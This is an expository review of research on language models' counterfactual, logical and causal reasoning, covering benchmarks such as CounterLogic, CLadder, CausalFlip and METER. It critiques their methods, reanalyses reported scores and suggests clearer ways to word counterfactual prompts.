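The table shows results on two tests. TempEvalQA-Bi is about events that the text states, and TRACIE includes events that the text only implies. "Inconsistency" is the percentage of groups of near-identical questions in which the model got at least one wrong, so lower is better.

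| Test and model | Accuracy: chain of thought | Accuracy: self-consistency | Accuracy: Kim and Hwang | Inconsistency: chain of thought | Inconsistency: Kim and Hwang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TempEvalQA-Bi: Llama 3 8B | 69.6 | 70.8 | 75.9 | 50.0 | 32.7 |
| TempEvalQA-Bi: Llama 3 70B | 80.4 | not run | 87.3 | 31.3 | 19.2 |
| TempEvalQA-Bi: GPT-4o mini | 81.3 | 85.5 | 88.8 | 29.0 | 19.6 |
| TempEvalQA-Bi: GPT-4o | 90.4 | 91.7 | 93.8 | 17.4 | 8.0 |
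| TRACIE: Llama 3 8B | 63.0 | 64.9 | 68.8 | 56.0 | 39.8 |
| TRACIE: Llama 3 70B | 80.1 | not run | 86.5 | 31.8 | 12.0 |
| TRACIE: GPT-4o mini | 73.2 | 73.6 | 82.5 | 42.7 | 20.2 |
| TRACIE: GPT-4o | 80.2 | 80.1 | 85.8 | 32.4 | 17.6 |

Extra computation can't explain these gains, since self-consistency drew 40 samples per question and Kim and Hwang's method used three prompts. The inconsistency figures are closer to a strict measure of accuracy, because a model that gets both questions of a pair wrong counts as inconsistent even if its answers are compatible. Some of the leads are also small. On TempEvalQA-Bi, a method in which GPT-4o revised its own answer scored 93.1%, about three questions behind on a test of 448.

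The worked examples may be a confound here too, because the method needs examples of changed questions as well as originals. Kim and Hwang checked this with Llama 3 8B on MCTACO, a test that also covers how long events last and how often they happen. Chain of thought with 12 worked examples got 78.9% right, and their method with 11 got 78.7%. Their method was slightly less inconsistent (57.7% against 60.0%), but it no longer had an advantage in accuracy.

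Llama 3 8B did best with one changed question in the prompt, and its inconsistency rose with three, five or seven. The method also helped little with questions that give explicit dates. On a test of comparing dates, Llama 3 8B scored 67.3% with the method and 74.0% with an ordinary chain of thought, probably because these questions depend on arithmetic and swapping "before" and "after" doesn't help the model.

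The same idea could make up for the main weakness of double counterfactual consistency, which never checks the middle answer. If the user chooses a change whose effect is known in advance, the first two answers must differ by that amount. Raising the price of each of 12 pens by $1 must add $12 to the total, so a model that answers $15 and then $16 has failed before the third question.

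## When the premise or the answer contradicts what the model believes

A model can easily suppose that pens cost $4 instead of $3, because it has no stored fact about the price. Supposing that Paris is in Italy is harder, because that contradicts something the model learned in training. Even when the premise is ordinary, the right answer can conflict with what the model expects. For example, when some daycare centres in Israel began to fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late.

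### Reasoning from a false premise

The base-9 additions described earlier come from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a broad early test of this problem. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and three other models 11 kinds of task under the usual rules and under changed ones, such as chess with the knights and bishops swapped. The models mostly beat chance under the changed rules but did consistently worse than under the usual ones. Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models had understood the change, for example by asking which number follows another in base 9. A model that passes this check but gets the sums wrong has understood the premise and failed to apply it.

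Changing the rules of a task can also make it harder. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this by keeping the logic the same and changing only how believable the conclusion is. Its test, CounterLogic, contains 1,800 arguments in nine logical forms. Half are valid, meaning the conclusion follows from the premises. The conclusion is true in the real world for half of the valid arguments and half of the invalid ones, so knowing the facts doesn't help a model judge validity.

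One of their examples shows the effect in a matched pair:

- If all cars are vehicles, then all aircraft are planes. But some aircraft are not planes. Are there cars that aren't vehicles?
- If all vehicles are cars, then all aircraft are planes. But some aircraft are not planes. Are there vehicles that aren't cars?

The same reasoning gives the answer yes to both questions. Over repeated attempts, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered yes to the second question but no to the first, whose correct answer contradicts the fact that cars are vehicles.

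Joishy and colleagues ran 11 models on CounterLogic and five other sets of questions, using chain-of-thought prompts that told the models to ignore whether the premises were true. On valid arguments, the models averaged 72% when the conclusion was believable and 58% when it wasn't.

That 14-point gap is an average of very different results. The gap was 27 points on a set of syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion) but only about 4 points on CounterLogic itself. The labels also vary in quality, because only CounterLogic and the syllogisms came with labels for which conclusions are true. For the other four sets, whether a conclusion counted as believable was based on the models' own judgments.

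In CounterLogic, the gap exceeded 30 points for two forms that involve negation. One is the disjunctive syllogism, which starts from two claims, at least one of them true, and concludes that the second is true because the first is false. For example, either no pines are trees or all dogs are labradors; some pines are trees; so all dogs are labradors. The other, the destructive dilemma, combines two "if" statements with the information that at least one of their consequences is false. Because the gap averages about 4 points across all nine forms, the other seven together must show a slight advantage for unbelievable conclusions. This contradicts Joishy and colleagues' claim that the failure is universal across the nine forms. Longer chains of reasoning didn't widen the gap.

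Some of the gap also arises because models lose the help of familiar content. When Joishy and colleagues replaced the nouns in the syllogisms with random letters, accuracy was between the scores for the believable and unbelievable versions. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in longer texts. They replaced the names, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia passages with invented ones and asked the same questions. All nine models did worse on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, by up to 15.7 points on one type of question. They rarely gave the real-world answer, so reciting memorized answers doesn't explain most of the errors. A fair test of a false premise therefore needs both a familiar version and an unfamiliar one that doesn't contradict what the model believes.

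### Flag and Reason

Joishy and colleagues suspected that the models could follow the logic but had trouble setting their knowledge aside. Their remedy, Flag and Reason, uses two prompts in the same conversation:

1. Flag. The model sees only the conclusion and says whether it is factually correct, yes or no.
2. Reason. The model sees the whole argument and says whether the conclusion follows, regardless of whether the premises are true.

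The separate first answer seems to be essential. When Joishy and colleagues put both instructions into one prompt, the gain disappeared.

They report that the method halved the average gap, from 14 points to 7, and raised accuracy by 4 points. Averaging their detailed scores gives slightly smaller effects, with a remaining gap of 7.9 points and an accuracy gain of 3.4. The table shows these averages for each set of questions. The gap is measured only on valid arguments, while accuracy is measured on all arguments.

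| Test | Gap: ordinary prompt | Gap: Flag and Reason | Accuracy: ordinary prompt | Accuracy: Flag and Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 27.3 | 10.9 | 82.1 | 89.6 |
| LogicBench | 17.9 | 0.7 | 74.4 | 74.9 |
| FOLIO | 15.4 | 15.5 | 80.1 | 80.5 |
| KNOT, implicit conflicts | 13.2 | 11.9 | 20.7 | 26.8 |
| CounterLogic | 4.3 | 3.5 | 82.6 | 83.6 |
| KNOT, explicit conflicts | 4.2 | 4.8 | 54.8 | 59.5 |

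Almost all of the narrowing comes from the syllogisms and LogicBench, and accuracy on LogicBench barely changed. A model can close the gap without reasoning better, because the gap is measured only on valid arguments. If the model accepted more arguments of every kind, it would score higher on valid ones and lower on invalid ones.

The CounterLogic results suggest that some of this happened. Accuracy on valid arguments rose from 73.5% to 79.1%, but overall accuracy rose by only one point. Since half the arguments are invalid, accuracy on those must have fallen from about 92% to 88%. Overall accuracy on the syllogisms rose by more than 7 points, which is better evidence for the method.

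The benefit also depends on the model. GPT-4o gained about 7 points on average across the six sets. Of the two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini gained 1 point and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.3. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 95.5% to 84.1% on the syllogisms. Flag and Reason is easy enough to try on a model that doesn't already reason at length, but the trial should include invalid arguments and a version with an unrelated yes-or-no question in the first turn, to check whether any first question would help as much.

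### Whether more reasoning is enough

An experiment with small networks shows how step-by-step reasoning can overcome a stored fact. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained networks on many rankings, one of which was far more common than the rest, then gave them that ranking in reverse. This is like knowing that windmills are larger than trucks and trucks larger than toasters, but having to reason as if the opposite were true. Networks that had to answer immediately followed the familiar ranking and did worse than chance on items that weren't next to each other. When networks could work through the stated relations, their answers shifted towards the new ranking, and comparing items further apart took more steps.

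Large models don't always make this shift. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), models judged syllogisms step by step with an instruction to ignore plausibility. Their written reasoning often had the same bias as their direct answers, and included objections such as that birds obviously aren't cows.

Models that think at length by default may do better. *DERELAB* (2026) tests whether models revise a conclusion when later evidence contradicts it. Bias towards the earlier belief was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. But with extended thinking, Qwen3-32B showed almost no bias on the reasoning type where most models were more biased.

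If an argument can be written in formal logic, a program can check whether it is valid. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system in which models with 4 billion parameters translate arguments into logical formulas and a theorem prover checks them. The system was about 95% accurate on most of its tasks, and believability affected it much less than it affected models of the same size that judged the arguments directly. The prover can't correct a bad translation, but an argument's believability doesn't affect its check.

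### Changing one fact and keeping the rest

A model can judge a syllogism using only the information in it, but most what-if questions also require some outside knowledge. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) ask which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To give the expected answer, Italy, the model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the tower is in Paris.

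They tested this with yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, using four kinds of premise. The table gives rough accuracy for GPT-4o, with and without a chain of thought, and for GPT-5 in thinking mode.

| The premise | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with stored knowledge | Excessive rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90% or more |
| Adds something new | Excessive rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60 to 75% |
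| Contradicts stored knowledge | Excessive rain makes deserts expand. Does it help cacti grow? | Near 50% |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does excessive rain cause flooding? | High, and nearly perfect for GPT-5 |

Guessing would score 50%, so reasoning seems not to have helped the models when the premise contradicted facts they had learned. Yamin and colleagues suggest that training for factual accuracy makes models less likely to set such facts aside.

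The low scores may also partly reflect disagreement about what the questions mean. The prompt tells the model to assume the new causal link, but it doesn't say whether the link replaces existing knowledge or adds to it. If rain makes deserts expand, there may be more room for cacti. But too much water also rots their roots, and nothing in the prompt rules this out, so a careful reader could answer either way. The version of the prompt without a chain of thought even invites the model to "extrapolate beyond the given context".

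The Eiffel Tower question has a milder form of the same weakness. France built the tower for a world's fair marking the centenary of the French Revolution, so if Paris had always been Italian, there might be no tower. The expected answer assumes that the premise changes the border but not the city's buildings.

Training on such questions can produce the opposite fault. Yamin and colleagues taught small networks a set of invented facts, then trained them on counterfactual questions about those facts. The networks quickly learned to repeat whatever the premise mentioned. In the earlier example, this gives the right answer when Paris moves to Italy, but it fails when New York moves to Canada and the question is about the Eiffel Tower, which is still in France. These networks never did well on questions with irrelevant premises, although such questions made up a third of their training questions.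 Networks that were trained with counterfactual examples from the start did learn to handle all three kinds of question.

Anyone testing a prompt meant to handle false premises should therefore include some that are irrelevant to the question. Otherwise, a model that copies the premise into its answer may appear to reason from it.

### When the right answer is surprising

When a premise is false, the model can see which fact to set aside. It gets no such signal when the question describes the real world but the answer is surprising, because its own expectation is what misleads it. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) studies this second case using 40 real policies whose effects were estimated in peer-reviewed work, and classifies each result as obvious, ambiguous or counterintuitive. The counterintuitive results include the daycare fines and a finding that violent crime falls when violent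 films are released, apparently because potential offenders are at the cinema.

Four models (GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6) answered 40 questions ten times with each of five prompts, for 8,000 trials in all. Twenty-six questions were two-sided, asking whether some outcome would have increased, decreased or not changed significantly without a given policy. The other 14 were one-sided, yes-or-no questions. The models got 98.7% of these right, but the correct answer was always "no", so the score is not very informative.

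These are the results on the two-sided questions, in percent:

| Prompt | All 26 cases | 8 counterintuitive cases |
|---|---|---|
| List mechanisms and confounders under set headings | 94.0 | 85.0 |
| Chain of thought | 93.1 | 83.8 |
| Direct question | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| "You are an experienced econometrician" | 53.3 | 64.7 |
| Analysts say the policy had no effect | 34.2 | 41.6 |

Chain of thought added 26.7 points over the direct question on obvious cases and 13.8 on counterintuitive ones. He calls this a "paradox" and argues that the model's first intuition anchors the reasoning that follows.

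Taking the most common of the ten answers raised accuracy on the two-sided counterintuitive cases only slightly, from 69% to 71.9%, because the models tended to repeat the same mistakes.

### Is there a paradox?

In He's statistical analysis, chain of thought multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 17.3 on obvious cases and by about 4.8 on counterintuitive ones. The method helped in both groups, so "paradox" is too strong a word. Asking for the reasoning still makes sense when a user doesn't know which kind of case they have.

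The smaller gain might be real. Both groups had similar room to improve, since accuracy on the direct question was 70% for the counterintuitive cases and, by calculation, about 73% for the other two-sided cases. But the comparison depends on only eight counterintuitive policies. If one of them went from always wrong to always right, their average would rise by 12.5 points, almost the entire difference between the two gains. Repeating each question ten times shows how stable a model's answer is, but doesn't add policies.

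The classification is uncertain too. He assigned the categories and had three other people predict the results without seeing the answers. Their agreement was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a result that surprised one of them often didn't surprise another. Some of the answers are also open to dispute. The answer key treats the question of whether concealed-carry laws increase violent crime as settled, but he acknowledges that researchers still debate it.

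Counterintuitive cases were not harder overall, either. Across all five prompts, the models got 69% of the two-sided counterintuitive cases right and 68.2% of the obvious ones. GPT-5.2 got 94.5% of the counterintuitive cases right, about the same as its score on all the two-sided cases. Of the four models, only GPT-4.1 did worse on counterintuitive cases (43.2%) than on two-sided cases as a whole (51.7%).

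The wording of the questions may explain some of the errors. They ask what would have happened without the policy, which reverses the direction of the published finding. For example, one study found that fines increased lateness, so the right answer is that lateness would have decreased without them. A model that recalls the finding correctly but fails to reverse it will answer "increase". When the right answer was "increase", 72% of the wrong answers were "decrease". The paper attributes this to intuition, but a failure to reverse the direction would produce the same pattern.

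The question also leaves the comparison unclear. Without the fines, lateness would have been lower than it was with them, but it might have been the same as before the centres introduced them. If the comparison is with the period before the fines, "no significant change" is a sensible answer, but the answer key counts it as wrong. The models got this case right only 39% of the time. Chain of thought may have helped on both obvious and surprising cases partly because it gave the models room to work out the direction of the change.

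### An invented expert opinion

The last prompt in He's experiment included a made-up claim that some analysts think the policy had no meaningful effect and that other factors explain the changes. Accuracy on two-sided questions fell from 72% when the model was asked directly to 34.2% with this prompt, about the same as guessing among three options.

The models behind this average differed widely. GPT-5.2 scored 94.3% on two-sided questions across all five prompts, so it must have scored at least 71.5% on this prompt, even if its scores on the other four were perfect. The other three models therefore averaged at most about 22%, which is worse than guessing.

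But the prompt changes more than the expert opinion. It asks whether the model agrees with the analysts and whether the outcome would have been "essentially the same", then requires one of the three directions as an answer. "No significant change" is the easiest way to express agreement, and it is never correct on the two-sided questions. This also penalises caution, which may be why the econometrician prompt did so badly. Of its errors, 65% were "no significant change".

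Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, show in more detail which opinions sway a model. In one of their simulated work chats, most sources put a company's customer retention at around 82%, while one analyst said 49%. The analyst's number had little influence when stated without support, but a great deal when the analyst described a plausible method and gave an impossibly narrow margin of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted in its reasoning that the margin looked suspicious, but still estimated retention at 52 to 55%.

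Telling models to evaluate the sources critically made no meaningful difference. A checklist that named the exact statistical errors lowered some models' reliance on the impossible figures, but it also lowered their reliance on valid ones. Pradhan and Goley call this "blanket skepticism", which is too harsh for some of their results. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the analyst), the checklist reduced GPT-5.4's reliance on impossible figures by 0.22 and on valid ones by only 0.04.

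For policy questions, leaving other people's conclusions out of the first prompt is safer. If an expert opinion matters, the user can add it afterwards with the evidence for it and see whether the model changes its answer for a good reason.

### When a model should resist

If someone asks a model to suppose that all cats are dogs, the model should accept the premise for the sake of the question, even though it contradicts its stored knowledge. But if someone claims that analysts have found no effect, the model should treat this as a claim about the real world and weigh it against its stored knowledge, which it should hold on to if that includes good evidence to the contrary. A prompt that begins "Given that the policy had no effect" could be either a supposition or a claim, so a model that questions it may be responding correctly.

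Some suppositions also deserve resistance because they don't determine an answer. Suppose 6 is prime. Is 6 divisible by 2? The answer depends on what stays fixed:

- If "prime" keeps its meaning, 6 has no divisors except 1 and itself, so the answer is no.
- If multiplication keeps its rules, 6 is still 2 × 3, so the answer is yes and "prime" must now mean something else.
- If both stay fixed, the premise is a contradiction, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction.

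Lewis's theory of counterfactuals can't settle whether 6 would be divisible by 2 if it were prime, because it counts every counterfactual with an impossible premise as true, so both "it would be" and "it wouldn't be" are true. Pearl's method doesn't settle it either. Switching off a sprinkler replaces one equation and leaves the weather unchanged, but whether a number is prime can't be changed separately from its divisors. A benchmark that expects a yes or no to such a question tests whether the model can guess what the author intended. The best response is to point out the conflict and ask which fact to give up.

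Other premises are possible but incomplete. A well-known example from philosophy is the question of what Julius Caesar would have done if he had been in command in the Korean War. He might have used the atom bomb if he had a modern general's knowledge, or catapults if he had only his own. Wang and colleagues' open-ended questions also have incomplete premises. For a world in which smartphones never caught on, the researchers accept answers about slower growth of the mobile internet, other portable devices or different ways of arranging to meet, provided the answers keep to the premise and explain the consequences. As with the haircut, a separate answer for each plausible assumption is more useful than a single one.

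### Saying what changes and what stays

Many of these problems disappear if the prompt is explicit about the supposed world. The following rewrites fix the questions discussed above:

| Unclear question | Clearer version |
|---|---|
| If Paris were in Italy, where would the Eiffel Tower be? | Suppose a treaty moved Paris to Italy last year and everything built there stayed in place. Which country is the Eiffel Tower in now? |
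| Rain makes deserts expand. Does it help cacti grow? | Suppose excessive rain made deserts expand and affected cacti in no other way. Would there be more cacti? |
| Suppose 6 is prime. Is 6 divisible by 2? | Suppose mathematicians redefined "prime" to include 6 and arithmetic stayed the same. Is 6 divisible by 2? |
| Without the fines, what would have happened to lateness? | While the fines were in force, did more or fewer parents come late than would have done in the same weeks without them? |

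The last version compares the two worlds over the same period and asks for the effect in the direction the study reports it. It also makes clear that the question is about a real policy, so the model should use what it knows.

When a premise is false, the prompt can state that it is only a supposition, that all other facts stay the same unless the change would affect them, and that the model should report any contradiction before answering. The user can also run Wu and colleagues' comprehension check by asking, in a separate call, which country Paris belongs to in the supposed world. If the answer is France, the premise needs rewording. If the answer is Italy but the model still places the tower in France, it has understood the premise but not applied it to the tower's location.

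A counterfactual prompt can specify too much. The clearer cactus question includes an instruction to ignore what the model knows about roots and water, so it no longer tests whether the model can choose the relevant knowledge itself. That is fine for a user who wants an answer under stated assumptions, but someone testing the model should specify only enough to make one answer correct and leave the model to supply the rest.

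## When the model follows the wording instead of the mechanism

Even a prompt that describes the counterfactual world precisely can contain a surface cue, a feature of the wording that predicts the expected answer but is irrelevant to the causal question. A model that has learned the cue can answer correctly without working out what causes what.

Many of CLadder's questions have such a cue, according to *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*. They give the probability of an outcome with and without some action, then ask whether the action will increase the outcome. Comparing the two numbers and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" gives the right answer almost every time, even when the question also includes a causal graph and five more probabilities. This shortcut fails on the earlier treatment example, where treated patients recovered less often overall even though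 the treatment helps.

A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, trained on surface features of CLadder questions got 87% right, about as many as current language models. Language models can learn these features too. Four that had probably never seen CLadder scored between 52% and 64%, and all four scored above 80% after training on 2,000 of its questions.

Some cues are much harder to spot. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 attempts, but almost never after the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question about other variables, it was right only 8% of the time.

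Deleting essential information had less effect. Five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points when the causal graph, the background or both were missing, and they stayed 11 to 21 points above chance when probabilities were missing. The researchers argue that accuracy should have fallen to 50% without those numbers. That standard is too strict when only one number is missing. If a question gives a 90% recovery rate without treatment but omits the rate with treatment, the missing rate is probably lower. Guessing this way would be right 75% of the time if both rates were equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100%. It can't explain the results when every number was missing, so the models must have used something else there, such as familiar associations or regularities in how CLadder's questions are constructed.

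The researchers also report that leading models score about 50% on CounterBench, and conclude that success on CLadder doesn't generalise. But the 2026 models that Wang, Du and colleagues tested on CounterBench did far better, so this conclusion is unreliable. More worryingly, the random forest scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so a score of around 80% is weak evidence of causal reasoning.

### When "what if" is the cue

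People rarely ask what would have happened if something irrelevant had been different. A model may therefore learn to answer "what if" questions with a changed outcome, and to base that outcome on the premise's wording.

Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, found that five early language models could override what they knew about the real world after a counterfactual premise, but most of them seemed to do so by relying on simple word cues. An earlier version of the study, *Counterfactual reasoning* (2022), checks for this by keeping the counterfactual premise but making the next sentence about reality. For example, a text might suppose that cats eat vegetables and then ask what owners really feed them. The right answer depends on the real world, but the word "vegetables" suggests the wrong one. Most of the models largely followed the word, and GPT-3 did so somewhat less.

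A phrase can also improve an answer without adding any relevant information. Zečević and colleagues asked GPT-3 whether a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers is heavier, and it chose the metal. When the prompt followed that answer with "what most people say, but in reality", GPT-3 completed the sentence correctly. The extra words suggest a trick question but add nothing about weight. A counterfactual prompt could raise accuracy in the same way, by hinting that the obvious answer is wrong.

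Causal language can mislead models too. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues describe "causal hallucination", where models infer causes that aren't there. They suggest this happens because writers mark causes with phrases such as "lead to" but seldom mention that two events are unrelated. Qwen models tend to make the opposite mistake, answering that the text contains too little information when it contains enough.

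### CausalFlip: similar questions, opposite answers

In *CausalFlip* (2026), Wang, Zhu and Li tried to design a test that a model would fail if it followed the wording. Each question involves three events in one of three basic structures:

- Confounder: one event causes the other two. A monsoon season increases umbrella sales and causes traffic jams.
- Chain: one event causes another, which causes the third.
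- Collider: two events each cause the third.

Each set of events has two questions with opposite answers. For example, the answer to "Will an increase in umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon season?" is no, but the answer to "Will the monsoon season cause an increase in umbrella sales and traffic jams?" is yes. One question from each pair goes into the training set and the other into the test set, so a model that repeats the answer it learned for these events will get the test question wrong.

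The answers are reversed in half of the pairs, so that the form of the question doesn't reveal the answer. For example, typing practice does improve typing speed during "city budget week", but the budget week causes neither the practice nor the faster typing.

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model with 3 billion parameters, in three ways. First, they trained it on answers alone. Second, they added written reasoning before each answer. Third, they started with the same reasoning but gradually stopped grading the model on it, beginning with the earliest words. They also tried the last two methods with an irrelevant passage before the reasoning. The table shows accuracy in percent.

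| Training | Confounder | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 61.2 | 62.9 |
| Answers only | 52.4 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| Written reasoning | 89.2 | 69.0 | 85.6 |
| Written reasoning, gradually dropped | 90.0 | 75.7 | 84.9 |
| Written reasoning, with irrelevant passage | 69.9 | 54.7 | 71.0 |
| Gradually dropped, with irrelevant passage | 76.9 | 69.2 | 76.8 |

The two small models trained only on answers seem to have learned almost nothing from them, although Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results to matching the wording. A model that always copied the answer from the matching training question would score 0%, and one that copied 40% of the time and guessed otherwise would score 30%. The first model actually scored 52 to 66%, within 3 points of its scores without training. The second model's scores also barely changed, staying between 50% and 54%.

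The task may be hard to learn from answers alone. Neither the form of the question nor the causal structure predicts the answer by itself, so a model has to combine them. The written reasoning makes this easier because it states the structure. For pairs like the monsoon one, the reasoning is a stock sentence saying that no causal path links the first two events and that adjusting for the third removes the misleading correlation.

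Both questions in a pair appear to share this sentence. If so, a model could memorise during training which sentence goes with umbrellas, traffic and monsoons, then reuse it in the test. It would only have to distinguish between the two questions. Matching the events would then improve the model's score, although the test was meant to penalise such matching, so 89.2% doesn't show that the model analysed the causal structure.

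The irrelevant passage lowered scores by an average of 16.1 points for the model trained on written reasoning and 9.2 points for the model whose reasoning was gradually dropped. The second method has an advantage here because the passage comes at the start, and the earliest words are the first it stops grading. The passage was in the training examples but not in the test prompts, which contained only the question and instructions on the answer format. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a user's prompt contains irrelevant text.

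It also doesn't show that asking for written reasoning in a prompt would bring similar gains, because prompting doesn't retrain the model. Users can still borrow the paired questions. A model that answers yes to everything gets one question in each pair right but never both, and a model that guesses gets both right only a quarter of the time.

### The order of the story and familiar causes

CausalFlip's test questions don't state the causal structure, so the model has to know it already. Even when a story states the structure explicitly, models may miss it. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, tested GPT-4o and two other models on stories that told events in causal order or in reverse. In one reversed story, a charity fundraiser was possible because of a wine tasting, which took place because of an art exhibition.

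GPT-4o did well when a story mentioned causes before effects but much worse when it mentioned effects first, especially in longer stories. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or adding worked examples made little difference. The stories were clear enough for people, who worked out the correct order in 98% of a sample of 100.

Models also made mistakes when a story contradicted familiar cause-effect pairs, even when it presented events in causal order. In one story, a stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which makes a woman happier. The job therefore leads to her happiness in the story, but the model's stored knowledge suggests otherwise.

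The researchers also made stories from CauseNet, a collection of causal claims from the web. GPT-4o wrote some of these stories, and others combined sentences from web pages. The table shows accuracy in percent for cause-effect pairs that agreed or conflicted with what the model had learned in training.

| Story and pair | Direct question | Chain of thought | Extracted graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4o, agrees | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
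| Written by GPT-4o, conflicts | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| Web sentences, agrees | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| Web sentences, conflicts | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |

For the last column, the researchers listed the events in random order, asked the model to arrange them all in a single causal chain, and read the answer from the chain. This also removed the disadvantage of reversed stories. But the improvement disappeared when they gave the model its chain together with a reversed story and asked the question again.

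Some of the improvement probably occurs because the prompt presents all the events as one chain, so the model only has to put them in order. The model can answer "no" when asked directly whether erosion can raise prices, but it can't reject that link when asked to order the chain. In stories with branching causes, extracting the graph didn't help noticeably.

A few of the expected answers are also debatable. One chain runs from higher prices to reduced demand to lower prices. In the web version, a general statement about prices and demand comes before an unrelated sentence about soybean and corn exports. A careful reader could deny that the higher prices caused the lower ones.

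A safer prompt would ask the model to list every causal link the text supports, quote the sentence behind each, and leave events unconnected where the text doesn't connect them. The user can then follow the links without asking the model to reread the story. Yamin and colleagues didn't test this version, but it keeps the step that helped and doesn't reveal that every event is connected.

### Irrelevant facts and unsupported answers in newer models

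More recent models have similar problems with ordinary texts. In *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote three multiple-choice questions about each of 4,145 passages. One is about a cause or effect in the text, one is about the result of a new action, and one is about what would have happened if something had been different. To make recall less useful, they kept only cause-effect pairs that three advanced models labeled unrelated when not given the passage.

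GPT-5 scored 93.0% on the questions about stated causes, 82.2% on interventions and 72.1% on counterfactuals. Gemini 3 Pro's scores were within a point of these. People scored 95.8%, 92.8% and 91.0%, so the counterfactual questions can't have been much harder in themselves.

Each wrong option represents a particular kind of mistake. The table gives approximate error counts for Gemini 3 Flash, calculated from the published percentages.

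| Type of wrong answer | Stated causes | Interventions | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| True but irrelevant fact | 193 | 204 | 230 |
| Not supported by the text | 122 | 438 | 705 |
| Contradicts the text or question | 51 | 172 | 367 |
| Cause and effect reversed | 57 | 139 | 93 |

Irrelevant facts cause slightly more errors on counterfactual questions than on questions about stated causes. Their share of all errors falls from 46% to 16% only because other errors increase much more. Li and colleagues treat distraction as mainly a problem with the simplest questions because of this lower share, but for the smaller Qwen3-4B, distraction errors roughly double, from 297 to 601.

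In one example, a medical report describes a patient with a blocked artery, and the question is what would happen if doctors performed the standard procedure to reopen it. The report supports the answer that the procedure would restore blood flow. One answer also claims that it would reduce mortality by 50%, which sounds like a medical finding but is unsupported because it appears nowhere in the report.

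Pointing out the relevant evidence in the prompt raised accuracy by 3 points on stated causes, 2.5 on interventions and 4.6 on counterfactuals. People had selected that evidence, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could find it on its own. Worked examples raised Gemini 3 Pro's counterfactual score from 73.1% to 77.5%. Asking for a chain of thought raised Llama 3.3 70B's score by about 5 points but lowered GPT-4o's by about 1.

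Zhao and colleagues warn that multiple-choice questions can allow shortcuts, and this applies to METER too. A model may rule out four poor options without understanding the mechanism, so its score doesn't measure how often its own written explanations would be sound.

### Are language models causal parrots?

Zečević and colleagues would attribute many of these failures to language models reproducing causal facts. Their formal argument uses what they call a meta structural causal model, whose observable data include facts about interventions in another model, such as an encyclopedia's description of how altitude affects temperature. They conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the fact was in its training data and training rewarded it as an answer. They acknowledge that they haven't proved this, and they consider a proof practically infeasible because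 it would require tracing the facts to their source and showing that they were the best answers in training.

High scores on familiar cause-and-effect pairs can't settle whether models reason about causes or recite facts from text. Kıcıman and colleagues reported in 2023 that models did very well at identifying the cause in pairs such as altitude and temperature. Zečević and colleagues respond that such facts are common in text, so recitation would produce the same result. They also question the answer key, since its creators don't guarantee that every answer is correct.

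Cases that no text describes are a better test. Zečević and colleagues asked about causal chains, some of them linking invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. GPT-4 answered all 15 questions correctly when given a few worked examples, but they object that a model can imitate the steps in such examples without understanding them. The objection is fair for some of their other results, because two older models scored 75% and 80% on a related test mainly by giving the same answer to nearly every question.

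That objection is less convincing for the programs with a hidden r, because o4-mini solved most of the short if-else programs and could not have done so by giving a fixed answer. The conjecture is about reciting facts, so it would not cover a model that recited a procedure, much as children can apply an arithmetic rule without understanding it. A procedure that works on new mechanisms is also what a user needs.

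Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, defend a view close to the parrot argument. They argue that training a model to predict each word from the words before it doesn't reliably teach causal order, because a sentence can mention an effect before its cause. The reversed stories fit this concern, but predicting from earlier words doesn't force a model to treat earlier events as causes. To predict what follows "because", for instance, it has to predict a cause.

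Chi and colleagues tested four models on questions based on 2024 news, published after the models' training data ends. All four did worse than on older tests, and Claude 3 Opus scored below 70% on the hard version. Chi and colleagues attribute the drop to unfamiliar content, but the questions may also have been more difficult, because the hard version includes deliberately misleading causes. A fairer comparison would use the same kinds of questions for old and new articles.

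The experiments with stories suggest that a model can extract the mechanism from a text and still follow the wording. GPT-4o often built the correct causal chain and then contradicted it when answering a direct question. The answer alone doesn't prove that a model reasoned causally or that it is incapable of doing so.

### Signs that a model is following cues

A user can look for several signs, preferably on more than one question, since any of them can have another explanation:

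- The model gives the same answer to two similar questions that should have opposite answers, like the pair about umbrellas and the monsoon.
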